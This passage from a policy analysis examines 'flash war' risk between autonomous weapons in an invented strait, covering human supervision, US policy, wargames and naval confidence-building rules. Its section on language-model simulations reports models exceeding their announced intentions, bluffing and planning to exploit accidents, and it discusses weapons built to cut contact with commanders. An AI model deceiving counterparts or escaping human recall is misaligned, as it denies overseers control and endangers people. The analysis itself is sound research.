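4. Nobody has the authority to halt both sides.

If all four are true and the combined response factor is above one, a small incident can set off a flash war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* gives a reason to expect a factor above one. Designers build military AI to win, and escalation, like firing in the prisoner's dilemma, may be the best immediate move for each side.

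### Are the responses automatic?

Some weapons can already fire without human approval. The Phalanx is a gun that defends US warships against missiles at the last moment, and crews can set it to fire by itself because they might lose the ship while waiting for approval. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines a more aggressive rule, under which an American combat drone classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. Both machines are destroyed, along with the records that could have explained what each did. Leys adds that a system might adopt a strategy of striking first that its commanders never foresaw.

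The main objection is that automatic defence does not have to escalate a clash. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the Phalanx and the Patriot, both fielded in the 1980s, can fire at threats faster than any person. No flash war has followed. A gun that destroys an incoming missile adds no force for the other side to answer, so its response factor is zero. The factor rises when a rule also lets the weapon attack whoever launched the missile. A navy could therefore automate missile defence and let people decide whether to attack the launcher.

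This distinction is harder to draw with drones, because a drone can be both launcher and missile. If A's gun shoots down a diving drone that was only taking pictures, B's software may classify that as an attack. The record since the 1980s is also less reassuring than it looks, because two rivals have seldom, if ever, faced each other with automatic weapons active on both sides.

### Do they outpace people?

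Scharre expects competition to push armed forces in this direction. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he describes drone swarms overwhelming human defenders, who then hand more of the work to machines, until people cannot supervise everything the machines do and have to trust them.

Distance gives some protection against a flash war, because missiles take time to arrive even if software decides to fire within milliseconds. With missiles flying at 700 metres a second, an exchange could take two seconds only if the fleets were within 700 metres of each other. At 14 kilometres, each missile takes 20 seconds to arrive. If each side fires only after the other's missile arrives, ten exchanges take nearly seven minutes, which is long enough for an alert officer to intervene.

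The protection is weaker if the software responds before a hit. A boat that fires as soon as it detects a launch responds within a second at any distance. Jamming and cyberattacks also arrive almost instantly. The two-second exchange is therefore most plausible between machines that are close together or that fire on warning.

### Can supervisors interrupt in time?

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how dangerous the task is and how much time passes between the failure and the correction. Suppose a faulty patrol boat fires a missile every three seconds, and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and send a stop order. The boat will fire about ten missiles in that time, and 20 boats with the same fault will fire about 200.

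Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites research showing that this tendency grows stronger as decision time shortens. A supervisor in a fast clash is therefore least likely to question the software when a mistake could spread the furthest.

People can also misunderstand what their own controls do. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Ten days later, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. In the mode the system was in, that order made it fire automatically, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy jet. The director either did not know the order would do this or forgot under pressure. According to Scharre,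 the military then effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion.

The crew that fired on the Tornado may also have had much less time than the minute in Abraham's account. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds.

The best reply to this premise is that a supervisor does not have to react quickly if the weapon stops by itself. A weapon that waits for approval before each attack fails safe when its operator is confused or asleep. Scharre argues that in many cases seeking approval need not take much longer, since the person only authorises the target and does not steer the weapon.

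Supervisors can also end a clash without catching every mistake. If officers on both sides block one answer in five, each side's response factor falls from 1.2 to 0.96 and the clash dies out. If only A's officers intervene, they have to block about 31 percent of A's answers to end the clash. But an officer who approves everything leaves the factor at 1.2, however long the approval takes.

### What US policy requires

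The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides.

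The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the approval process, but no major new limits, according to experts who spoke to Breaking Defense. It also does not require senior officials to review some supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. If A had copied these rules, the self-defence software on its patrol boats might have been exempt from that review.

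A system's legal category may reveal little about the human role. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons capable of full autonomy remain semi-autonomous only by policy. An order could change their mode in a crisis, and an outside rival would see no difference. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive also leaves out decision-support systems, the software that recommends targets to commanders. A person formally makes the decision, but the software has already selected the options that person sees.

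On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify how quickly that action must be possible.

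Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risk of friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might manipulate systems the military had fielded in a hurry to trigger such incidents, because an ally that lost people might close its bases or airspace to US forces. B could likewise try to trick A's boats into firing on one of C's aircraft.

Congress may go further than the directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require ways to intervene in or stop an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could supply missing evidence. The draft also urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.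 *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, while the Pentagon was speeding up its adoption of drones and AI.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it and they notified Congress. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that must respond without delay.

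The group argues that people given less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that more time helps up to about seven seconds. One of the two studies it cites tested how quickly people could take in traffic on a simulated road, and judging whether a drone is about to attack is probably harder. The group also writes that at ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, which fits awkwardly with its five-second rule. It describes five seconds as a bare minimum that works only with good training and displays.

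In the feedback model, a five-second wait on both sides lengthens each exchange from two seconds to 12, so the 38-fold growth takes two minutes instead of 20 seconds. If only A waits, the growth takes 70 seconds. The delay does not reduce the growth unless someone uses it to refuse an attack.

The exemption for urgent defence is the larger gap, since a flash war would probably start in encounters where urgent defence is needed. Yet a ship under attack needs the exemption, because a missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 3.5 kilometres in five seconds. A better rule would exempt only the shot that stops an incoming weapon and apply the delay to any attack on the launcher. That delay could be much longer than five seconds, since destroying the launcher is seldom as urgent as stopping the missile.

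### People also misjudge and escalate

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee restraint. The crew of the Vincennes had more than three minutes to decide and still shot down an airliner. Fatigue and a desire for revenge can also affect people's decisions, but not software's. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment, but it begins with an Army Ranger platoon twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan.

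The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human intervention can make escalation worse by adding uncertainty to an unstable situation. It imagines a system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land connecting Poland to Lithuania, and offers several responses. With only minutes to act and no way to check the warning, a commander might simply follow the system, which would delay the response without adding any human judgment.

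These are good reasons not to treat human approval as a safety measure in itself, but weaker reasons to remove people. If one frightened captain makes a bad decision, another may make a better one, as the captain of the Sides did, whereas boats with identical software tend to make the same mistakes. People also usually escalate more slowly, which leaves time for someone else to object. A supervisor helps most when they can see evidence the weapon did not use and have enough time to examine it.

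### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, explained how this happened.

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading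 raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few real buyers remained.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. In the market for individual shares, many firms' programs had paused separately, leaving so few buyers and sellers that some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

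The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency trading the main driver of the crash. The regulators' staff gave more weight to the selling program and the disappearance of buyers. Either way, the crash supports part of the flash-war argument, because each program followed a rule that made some sense on its own and nobody had tested the combination. The selling program also treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, much as A's software might treat B's defensive fire as a new attack. Some human investors made the fall steeper by selling too.

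The comparison fails in other ways. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. A market crash also tends to limit itself, because shares that fall far enough attract buyers. The Center argues that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could happen even more easily on a battlefield. That is plausible for any single clash between automatic weapons, but such clashes are much rarer than automated trades. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, so even a very rare combination of events eventually occurs, while rival patrol boats seldom shoot at each other.

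### Why a battlefield has no circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast. US exchanges had one for the whole market in 2010, and regulators added breakers for individual shares after that year's crash. Circuit breakers work because the exchange sees every order and can refuse them all at once. Traders accept the halt because none of them can keep trading during it.

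The strait has no equivalent of the exchange. If only A's boats pause, they stop defending themselves, and B's drones can keep attacking and may sink them. The firms that paused separately in 2010 at least protected themselves by doing so.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would require a circuit breaker in every autonomous weapon. The breaker would measure escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If escalation passed a set level, weapons on both sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued. The Center cites the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for such cooperation.

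But each side would have to measure escalation with its own sensors, and the two would get different answers. Decoys could raise one side's count, and jamming could block a shared signal. B might also seize an island quickly and then trigger the pause to keep it. The Center accepts that aggressors might exploit the mechanism and defenders might suffer short-term defeats, but it considers these outcomes better than a wider war. A defender who expects to lose territory this way will probably not sign. Even if both sides signed, either could remove the breaker in a software update.

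The limit of ten missiles without a person's approval is a rough substitute that needs no central authority. A can adopt it alone, and it will stop A's part of the clash even if B cheats. But it can't stop B, so A needs enough crewed ships or short-range guns nearby to survive the pause.

### From a clash to a war

A clash can satisfy all four premises without being a war. Horowitz and Kahn separate the decision to start a military operation from the decisions about which targets to attack within it and when to use a particular weapon. The patrol boats act only at the last of these levels. They could empty their launchers in 20 seconds, but A's government would still have to decide whether to bomb B's ports.

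Leys gives two reasons why governments might then hold back. One is that destroyed machines have no grieving families. Iran's detention of ten US sailors in January 2016 caused an outcry in the United States, while China's seizure of an American underwater drone that December drew a muted reaction. The other is that leaders can blame a malfunction, whether or not there was one, which leaves no one to retaliate against.

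Both reasons can also work against peace. Governments may send uncrewed patrols where they would not have risked a pilot, so Leys expects such crises to become more frequent but less dangerous. The excuse of a malfunction would lose its value if B used it to cover deliberate attacks.

A government may also be unable to recall autonomous weapons it has sent out. In another part of the scenario in which an American drone attacks a Chinese radar, the United States has sent autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships, and both countries have then destroyed much of each other's communications. Two weeks later they agree on a ceasefire, but one submarine cannot receive the news and sinks a cruiser, and China breaks off the talks. The speed of the machines has little to do with this escalation. An order that expired after a few days would have prevented the attack, but it would also have ended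 the submarines' mission if the war had continued.

### Border policies written into drones

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes much worse outcomes, in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all people. In one scenario, countries automate their industries, trade less and come to see each other as expendable. They station millions of drones along disputed borders and hand control to AI systems, because people cannot coordinate so many machines.

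Leaders then use the drones' rules as a bargaining tool. To look tough in negotiations, they tighten their red lines and program them into the fleets. The rules cover small matters at first but prescribe excessive counterattacks. One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious line on the other side, which triggers a larger response. Leaders who want to reverse this find it difficult and look weak to their own public. The fighting spreads into a global war, and the machines keep fighting even as the people they were defending die.

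The first steps are easy to reproduce in the strait. Suppose one of B's drones strays 200 metres over the boundary.

| Step | Programmed rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shoots down intruders and chases any others up to 1 kilometre past the boundary | A's interceptors enter B's waters |
| 2 | B treats any intrusion deeper than 500 metres as a raid and attacks up to 3 kilometres inside A's waters | B hits A's patrol boats |
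| 3 | A answers any attack deeper than 2 kilometres by striking launch sites on shore | A bombs B's territory |

The chain continues because each response crosses the line that triggers the other side's next one. If A had limited the chase to 400 metres, the chain would have ended at the first step. But A can set a safe limit only if it knows where B's next line is. Although a secret firing distance may make a cautious opponent stay farther away, an automatic response is more likely to cross one of these lines when they are secret.

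Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as possible but do not estimate its probability. Many things would have to go wrong to reach the final stages, since drones run out of weapons, factories are easy targets and governments would have to keep losing people without shutting the machines down. The political step is easier to believe, because a leader who has publicly promised an automatic response may be unwilling to withdraw it even with weeks to think. In that case, faster supervision would not help.

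Some governments might want machines that they cannot call off. Leys considers whether the United States could reassure South Korea by positioning autonomous weapons that would strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed the border. To make the promise believable, the weapons would have to cut off contact with American commanders once triggered. A computer glitch or a large military exercise could then start the war the weapons were meant to prevent.

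A and B could keep some of the deterrent value of their programmed lines by giving each an expiry date. A leader could then let a dangerous rule lapse without announcing a retreat.

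## Evidence from wargames, simulations and real encounters

Nobody has recorded a flash war between two states' autonomous weapons, so the evidence on escalation is indirect. It comes from wargames in which experienced officials and officers respond to an invented crisis, simulations in which language models make the decisions, and real incidents in which one country destroyed another's drone.

### RAND's game with autonomy settings

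*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict fought with AI and autonomous systems. Players put their systems on different autonomy settings to show resolve. The systems' speed also led to escalation that the players had not intended.

A military can show resolve by setting its machines, such as patrol boats, to fire without human approval, because a rival can then no longer count on an officer hesitating. But the rival cannot see this setting from outside and has little reason to believe an announcement about it. The setting is also dangerous because it removes the person who could stop a mistake.

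The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. The RAND team also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

This was one game with no comparison group. If machine speed caused escalation in only 5 percent of games, a single game would still have a 5 percent chance of showing it, so the result is compatible with almost any rate above that. A wargame's rules also determine how fast its machines act. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) reports two further games with autonomous combat vehicles, but those games explored how the vehicles would perform in a small battle.

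### An automatic defence system fires on militia boats

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger game with a scenario close to the invented strait. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, were asked to advise the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. Boats of China's maritime militia were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group. The group's commander wanted to switch on a new AI system that links the ships' defences, tells friend from foe and can fire with or without human approval.

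The researchers varied the briefing at random. Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85 percent of the time, and others read 95–99 percent. Some read that the crew was well trained, and others that it had only basic training. Neither difference significantly affected what the teams recommended.

That is surprising, because accuracy matters greatly when attackers are rare. If 1 percent of the boats were hostile, an alarm would be right about 4 percent of the time at 80 percent accuracy and about 25 percent of the time at 97 percent accuracy. The experts may have overlooked this, but the study may also have missed a real effect because its sample was small. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, a true difference of 50 versus 75 percent would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time.

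In the second half of the game, the president used the system regardless of the team's advice, and a destroyer fired on the militia boats and killed many of their crew. Some teams then learned that China was moving to take control of the sea and airspace around Taiwan, while others learned that it had called for calm and pulled its boats back. China's posture changed how the teams responded.

All the players advised the country whose machine had fired. Nobody played the Chinese leaders, who would have had to decide whether the deaths were an accident, and no team was given a version in which a human gunner caused the same deaths. The game therefore does not show whether a rival would forgive a machine's mistake.

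### Not knowing how much AI a rival uses

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that CSIS ran in early 2023 to test whether people act differently when they know little about a rival's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening an ally. The two groups had the same briefing except for the intelligence on the rival's AI. One group knew how much AI the rival used and that the two sides were evenly matched, while the other did not.

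The organisers had fixed the rival's moves in advance. The rival started a crisis, then killed four of the players' military advisers in a limited strike, and finally attacked targets across the whole region, including the players' early-warning radars.

For most of the game, the information made no significant difference. Both groups mixed diplomacy with military and economic pressure, applied similar amounts of pressure on average and saw a similar risk of nuclear escalation. They did not differ significantly in which parts of the rival's military network they wanted to hit. But in the last round, the players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while the uninformed players chose more aggressive but still non-nuclear ones. The uninformed players hoped a hard strike would end the fighting and make up for what they didn't know.

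This result fits the assurance game, in which doubt about the other side is a reason to fire first. But it is one significant result among at least six comparisons. If the information had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would still produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time. The players also talked in groups, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group. Because the rival's moves were fixed, the game can't show whether the harder strikes would have made the war worse.

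The evidence from the first round is weaker. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest type of signal ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who didn't know chose medium-strength moves more often, 23 times compared with 14, apparently to test how the rival would react. That may be sensible against human opponents, but in the strait, a probe meant to reveal B's firing rule could also cause B to fire.

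The players did not know how much AI the rival had. In the strait, B keeps secret only the rule for when its drones fire. No published game appears to have hidden only that rule from its players.

### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

Leys's suggestion that governments may hold back after losing a machine has some experimental support. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg compared the loss of drones and crewed aircraft in wargames, surveys and discussions about similar incidents. He found that the loss of a drone tends to bring milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website.

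The Forge's article argues that drones still cause escalation, because commanders take more risks when no lives are at stake. This could be true even if governments retaliate less often for lost drones than for lost crewed aircraft. Suppose a government retaliates for half of the crewed aircraft it loses and a fifth of the drones. Ten lost crewed aircraft would lead to five retaliations. If rivals shoot down three times as many drones because it seems safe, the 30 lost drones would lead to six. Lin-Greenberg's experiments provide evidence about how often governments retaliate, but not about how many more drones their rivals would shoot down.

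In 2019, Iran shot down a US Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a strike in return, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, out of concern about proportionality and escalation. The United States instead used cyberattacks against Iranian radars and missile batteries. In 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on the drone's sensors. The United States did not respond with force.

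The Forge's article treats both incidents as escalation, since Iran and Russia probably would not have risked the same actions against a crewed aircraft. But both stayed limited, probably in part because no pilot died. The Global Hawk incident nearly led to a strike, which was avoided because preparing it took long enough for the president to reconsider. A rule requiring an automatic strike on any launcher that had fired would have left no time for that.

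A third incident escalated further. In February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. According to The Forge, Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and other targets near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. Shooting down the drone did not satisfy Israel's leaders, and the fighting grew once crewed aircraft were involved.

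People made the decisive choices in all three cases. Iranian commanders decided to shoot at the Global Hawk, and an American president decided not to bomb. A Russian pilot flew too close to the MQ-9. Israel's leaders ordered the strikes in Syria. The incidents help show how governments respond to losing drones, but they provide almost no evidence about how two automatic systems would behave when facing each other. There are also too few of them to be reassuring. If half of all such incidents led to war, two in a row would both stay limited a quarter of the time.

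### Language models in charge of countries

Researchers can run many more games if language models replace the human players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which eight copies of one model each controlled an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

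Those models are long out of date, and the results depended heavily on settings. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the most peaceful of the three scenarios with a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times for each setting. Reducing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. In a separate test, asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

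Fewer than 50 words of instructions made the model escalate much less, which is encouraging for anyone who controls the instructions. But a few careless or hostile words could probably make it more aggressive. The study also did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims, and a country can avoid escalation by giving in.

Lamparth and colleagues made a rare comparison with people by having three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the Taiwan game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on only 9, so the more capable models did not imitate the experts more closely. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the models' choices, so a government would have learned little about a particular rival's leaders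 by using these models to predict their behavior.

### Did the models do what they announced?

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with one model leading each of two rival powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. Neither saw the other's action until both had chosen. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but described them to the models only in words, without the scores.

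Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72–75 percent of turns, and Gemini in 50 percent. Claude matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced once it was choosing nuclear-level actions. An opponent that trusted Claude's announcements because of its low-stakes record would usually have underestimated those actions. A would face the same risk if it judged B's drones by 30 uneventful passes.

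In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers Claude's and GPT-5.2's forecasts fairly accurate. But major conventional operations score 80 on the scale and nuclear signalling scores 125, so a forecast that is off by 85 points can miss a move from one to the other.

Deadlines made the forecasts much less reliable. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all of them, but it won 75 percent of games with a deadline. In one of these, it often did less than it threatened for 18 turns, then launched a large set of nuclear strikes on the 19th, just after Gemini had predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. In another game, Gemini noted that the opponent's repeated bluffs might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

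Each nuclear-level action in the simulation also had a 5–15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. At 10 percent, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is 65 percent. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when an accident escalated an extreme but less than total action chosen by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third deliberately. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, for example by letting the opponent think they were more reckless than they were. Only three of the 21 games had no accident, too few to show how much accidents changed the other games.

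At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer. The rules explain much of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game, so escalating further than the opponent was a good way to win. Real leaders also have to live in the country afterwards, which gives them a reason for restraint that the models lacked.

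### One question instead of a whole crisis

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a very different result by asking single questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which country the model was advising and some of the wording, and repeated every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

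Repetition accounts for some of the difference from Payne's games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of such games would include at least one nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring rules, the pressure on a losing side and the choice of models. A low rate on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would stay restrained through a long crisis.

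The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

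The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Two rivals could therefore buy the same model and receive different advice in the same situation. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, because real nuclear doctrines differ. They had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models are more warlike than the officials they might advise.

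### Why a simulated president is not a targeting program

A model playing a head of state reads a written account of a crisis and picks a policy. Its training text includes a great deal of writing about deterrence and reputation, and its explanations often draw on that writing. A target selector like Scaleout's only labels and ranks the objects in view. It does not assess its country's credibility and cannot decide to bluff. It escalates a clash if it mislabels an object or if people have given it a rule that calls for too strong a response.

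Formula-based target selectors and language models also need different tests. A formula-based selector should rank targets the same way each time it processes the same recording, so engineers can search for the inputs that make it fire. A language model may answer the same question differently each time but, unlike a simple target selector, it can take into account an explanation or a ceasefire proposal.

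The simulations are more relevant to the hours after a clash, when A's government might ask a model for options. A person would still decide, but a model that often suggests nuclear threats could make them seem normal, as Jensen and colleagues warn. The simulations are also relevant to forces that put language-model agents in charge of an encounter, but only loosely, because none of these studies gave a model live sensors or made it decide within seconds.

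### The sceptics' case

CSIS makes a strong case against the flash-war argument. When it ran its games, it found that claims about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody had tested them experimentally. It also argues that better information can calm a crisis, because rivals bargain badly when they are unsure of each other's strength. A program trained on past events would have seen many reconnaissance flights and very few wars, so it should treat the next flight as routine. Senior leaders are also unlikely to hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis.

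Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, reports on an expert workshop about a drone attack in the Baltic region. The participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missile strikes. Kunertova concludes that the use of AI by itself neither raises nor lowers the threshold for nuclear war, and that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties matter instead. One workshop is weak evidence, but Lin-Greenberg's experiments and the Global Hawk incident support the same conclusion.

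The argument about routine flights is right only if the program uses a realistic base rate and its owner has not set a low firing threshold out of fear. The argument about senior leaders is a good reason to doubt that machines would start a full-scale war, but it does not rule out a clash between patrol boats.

The point about casualties is the most persuasive. If it is right, a fight in which only uncrewed boats sink will usually not escalate. The dangerous cases in the strait would be those where a machine kills an allied crew or a boatload of fishermen, so preventing misidentification would do more to prevent war than slowing the machines down. Kunertova still expects fast, opaque systems to leave more room for miscalculation, and faults in complex systems to be hard to tell from enemy interference.

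### Which parts of the flash-war argument have been tested

| Premise | Evidence so far | What nobody has tested publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Machines respond automatically | Some fielded weapons can, and RAND's players chose autonomy settings | How two rivals' real firing rules respond to each other |
| They outpace people | Machine speed led to escalation in one RAND game | How often this happens, and at what distances |
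| Supervisors cannot interrupt in time | Patriot crews and the Gettysburg intervened too late | Whether trained supervisors with a good stop control could end a clash between two automated forces |
| Nobody can halt both sides | Russia helped end the 2018 exchange in Syria | Whether any outsider could do this within seconds |

None of this work measures the response factor, which determines whether a clash grows or dies out. Payne comes closest, finding that after one model took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. But that figure describes language models under rules that rewarded escalation, so it isn't a sound estimate for patrol boats. Measuring the response factor directly would be fairly inexpensive. Two teams could write firing rules for the same strait without seeing each other's work, run the rules against each other in a simulator and measure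 how much force each side returns for every shot it receives.

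## Rules, markings and signals between rivals

A and B could make a clash in the strait less likely by agreeing on how their machines behave near each other. Diplomats call such an agreement a confidence-building measure, which makes rivals' military behaviour easier to understand without limiting their arms. Navies have relied on a few such measures for more than 50 years, but nearly all assume that each ship has a crew.

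### The record of the rules at sea

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at close range. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missiles at each other. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

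Collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less severe but did not stop, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a Center for a New American Security report by the retired submarine officer Thomas Shugart. Soviet warships were still deliberately "shouldering" American ones in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed to the improvement, because relations between the two countries were also improving when they signed it.

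The international collision regulations, or COLREGs, apply to every vessel on the high seas and specify such things as which vessel gives way and which lights it shows. In 2014, navies around the western Pacific added the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary set of safety rules and radio procedures for warships that meet by chance. The United States and China drew on both in a memorandum the same year. Chinese warships have still risked collisions with American ships several times.

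An agreement may still limit the damage when one side breaks it. India and China had promised to restrict their forces along their disputed border, but their soldiers fought deadly clashes there from 2020. The soldiers used fists and clubs, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths by keeping firearms out of the fighting. A similar agreement in the strait would not stop B from starting a fight, but it could affect which weapons are within reach. But a violation can make a crisis worse if the other side treats it as a reason to retaliate.

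These rules do not fully cover uncrewed machines. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, also by Shugart, notes that the definitions in CUES and the 2014 memorandum appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum tells commanders not to shine a laser at the other side's personnel but has no rule against blinding a drone's camera. The collision regulations require a lookout, which an uncrewed boat cannot post. The Russian fighter pilot who dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone in 2023 would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had had a crew. Shugart doubts that better wording would have saved the drone, since the pilot was interfering with it on purpose.

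### How a rule of conduct gives earlier warning

A patrol boat's best evidence of an attack is the drone's final dive, which comes about five seconds before impact. If A and B agreed to a rule that no drone may fly straight at the other side's vessels or come within 1,000 metres of them, a breach could give the boat useful evidence much sooner.

Without the rule, a straight approach raises the probability of an attack only from 5 to 7 percent, because most harmless drones fly straight at the boat too. With the rule, suppose that 90 percent of attackers still do so but only 5 percent of harmless drones do, through faults or carelessness. The likelihood ratio is then 90/5 = 18, so a straight approach raises the probability to about 49 percent. If A noticed the course of a drone flying at 50 metres a second when it was 3 kilometres away, A would have a minute's warning before impact.

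B could cheat by having attackers obey the rule until the last moment, but they would then have to start their attack from at least 1,000 metres away, which would give A 20 seconds of warning instead of five. A can check compliance with its own radar, without access to B's software. B can also send probes that break the rule on purpose, but A can record each violation and protest.

### The 2024 proposals for uncrewed craft

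Shugart's proposals extend the naval rules to machines. The table applies five of them to the strait.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | How B could cheat | Can A check? |
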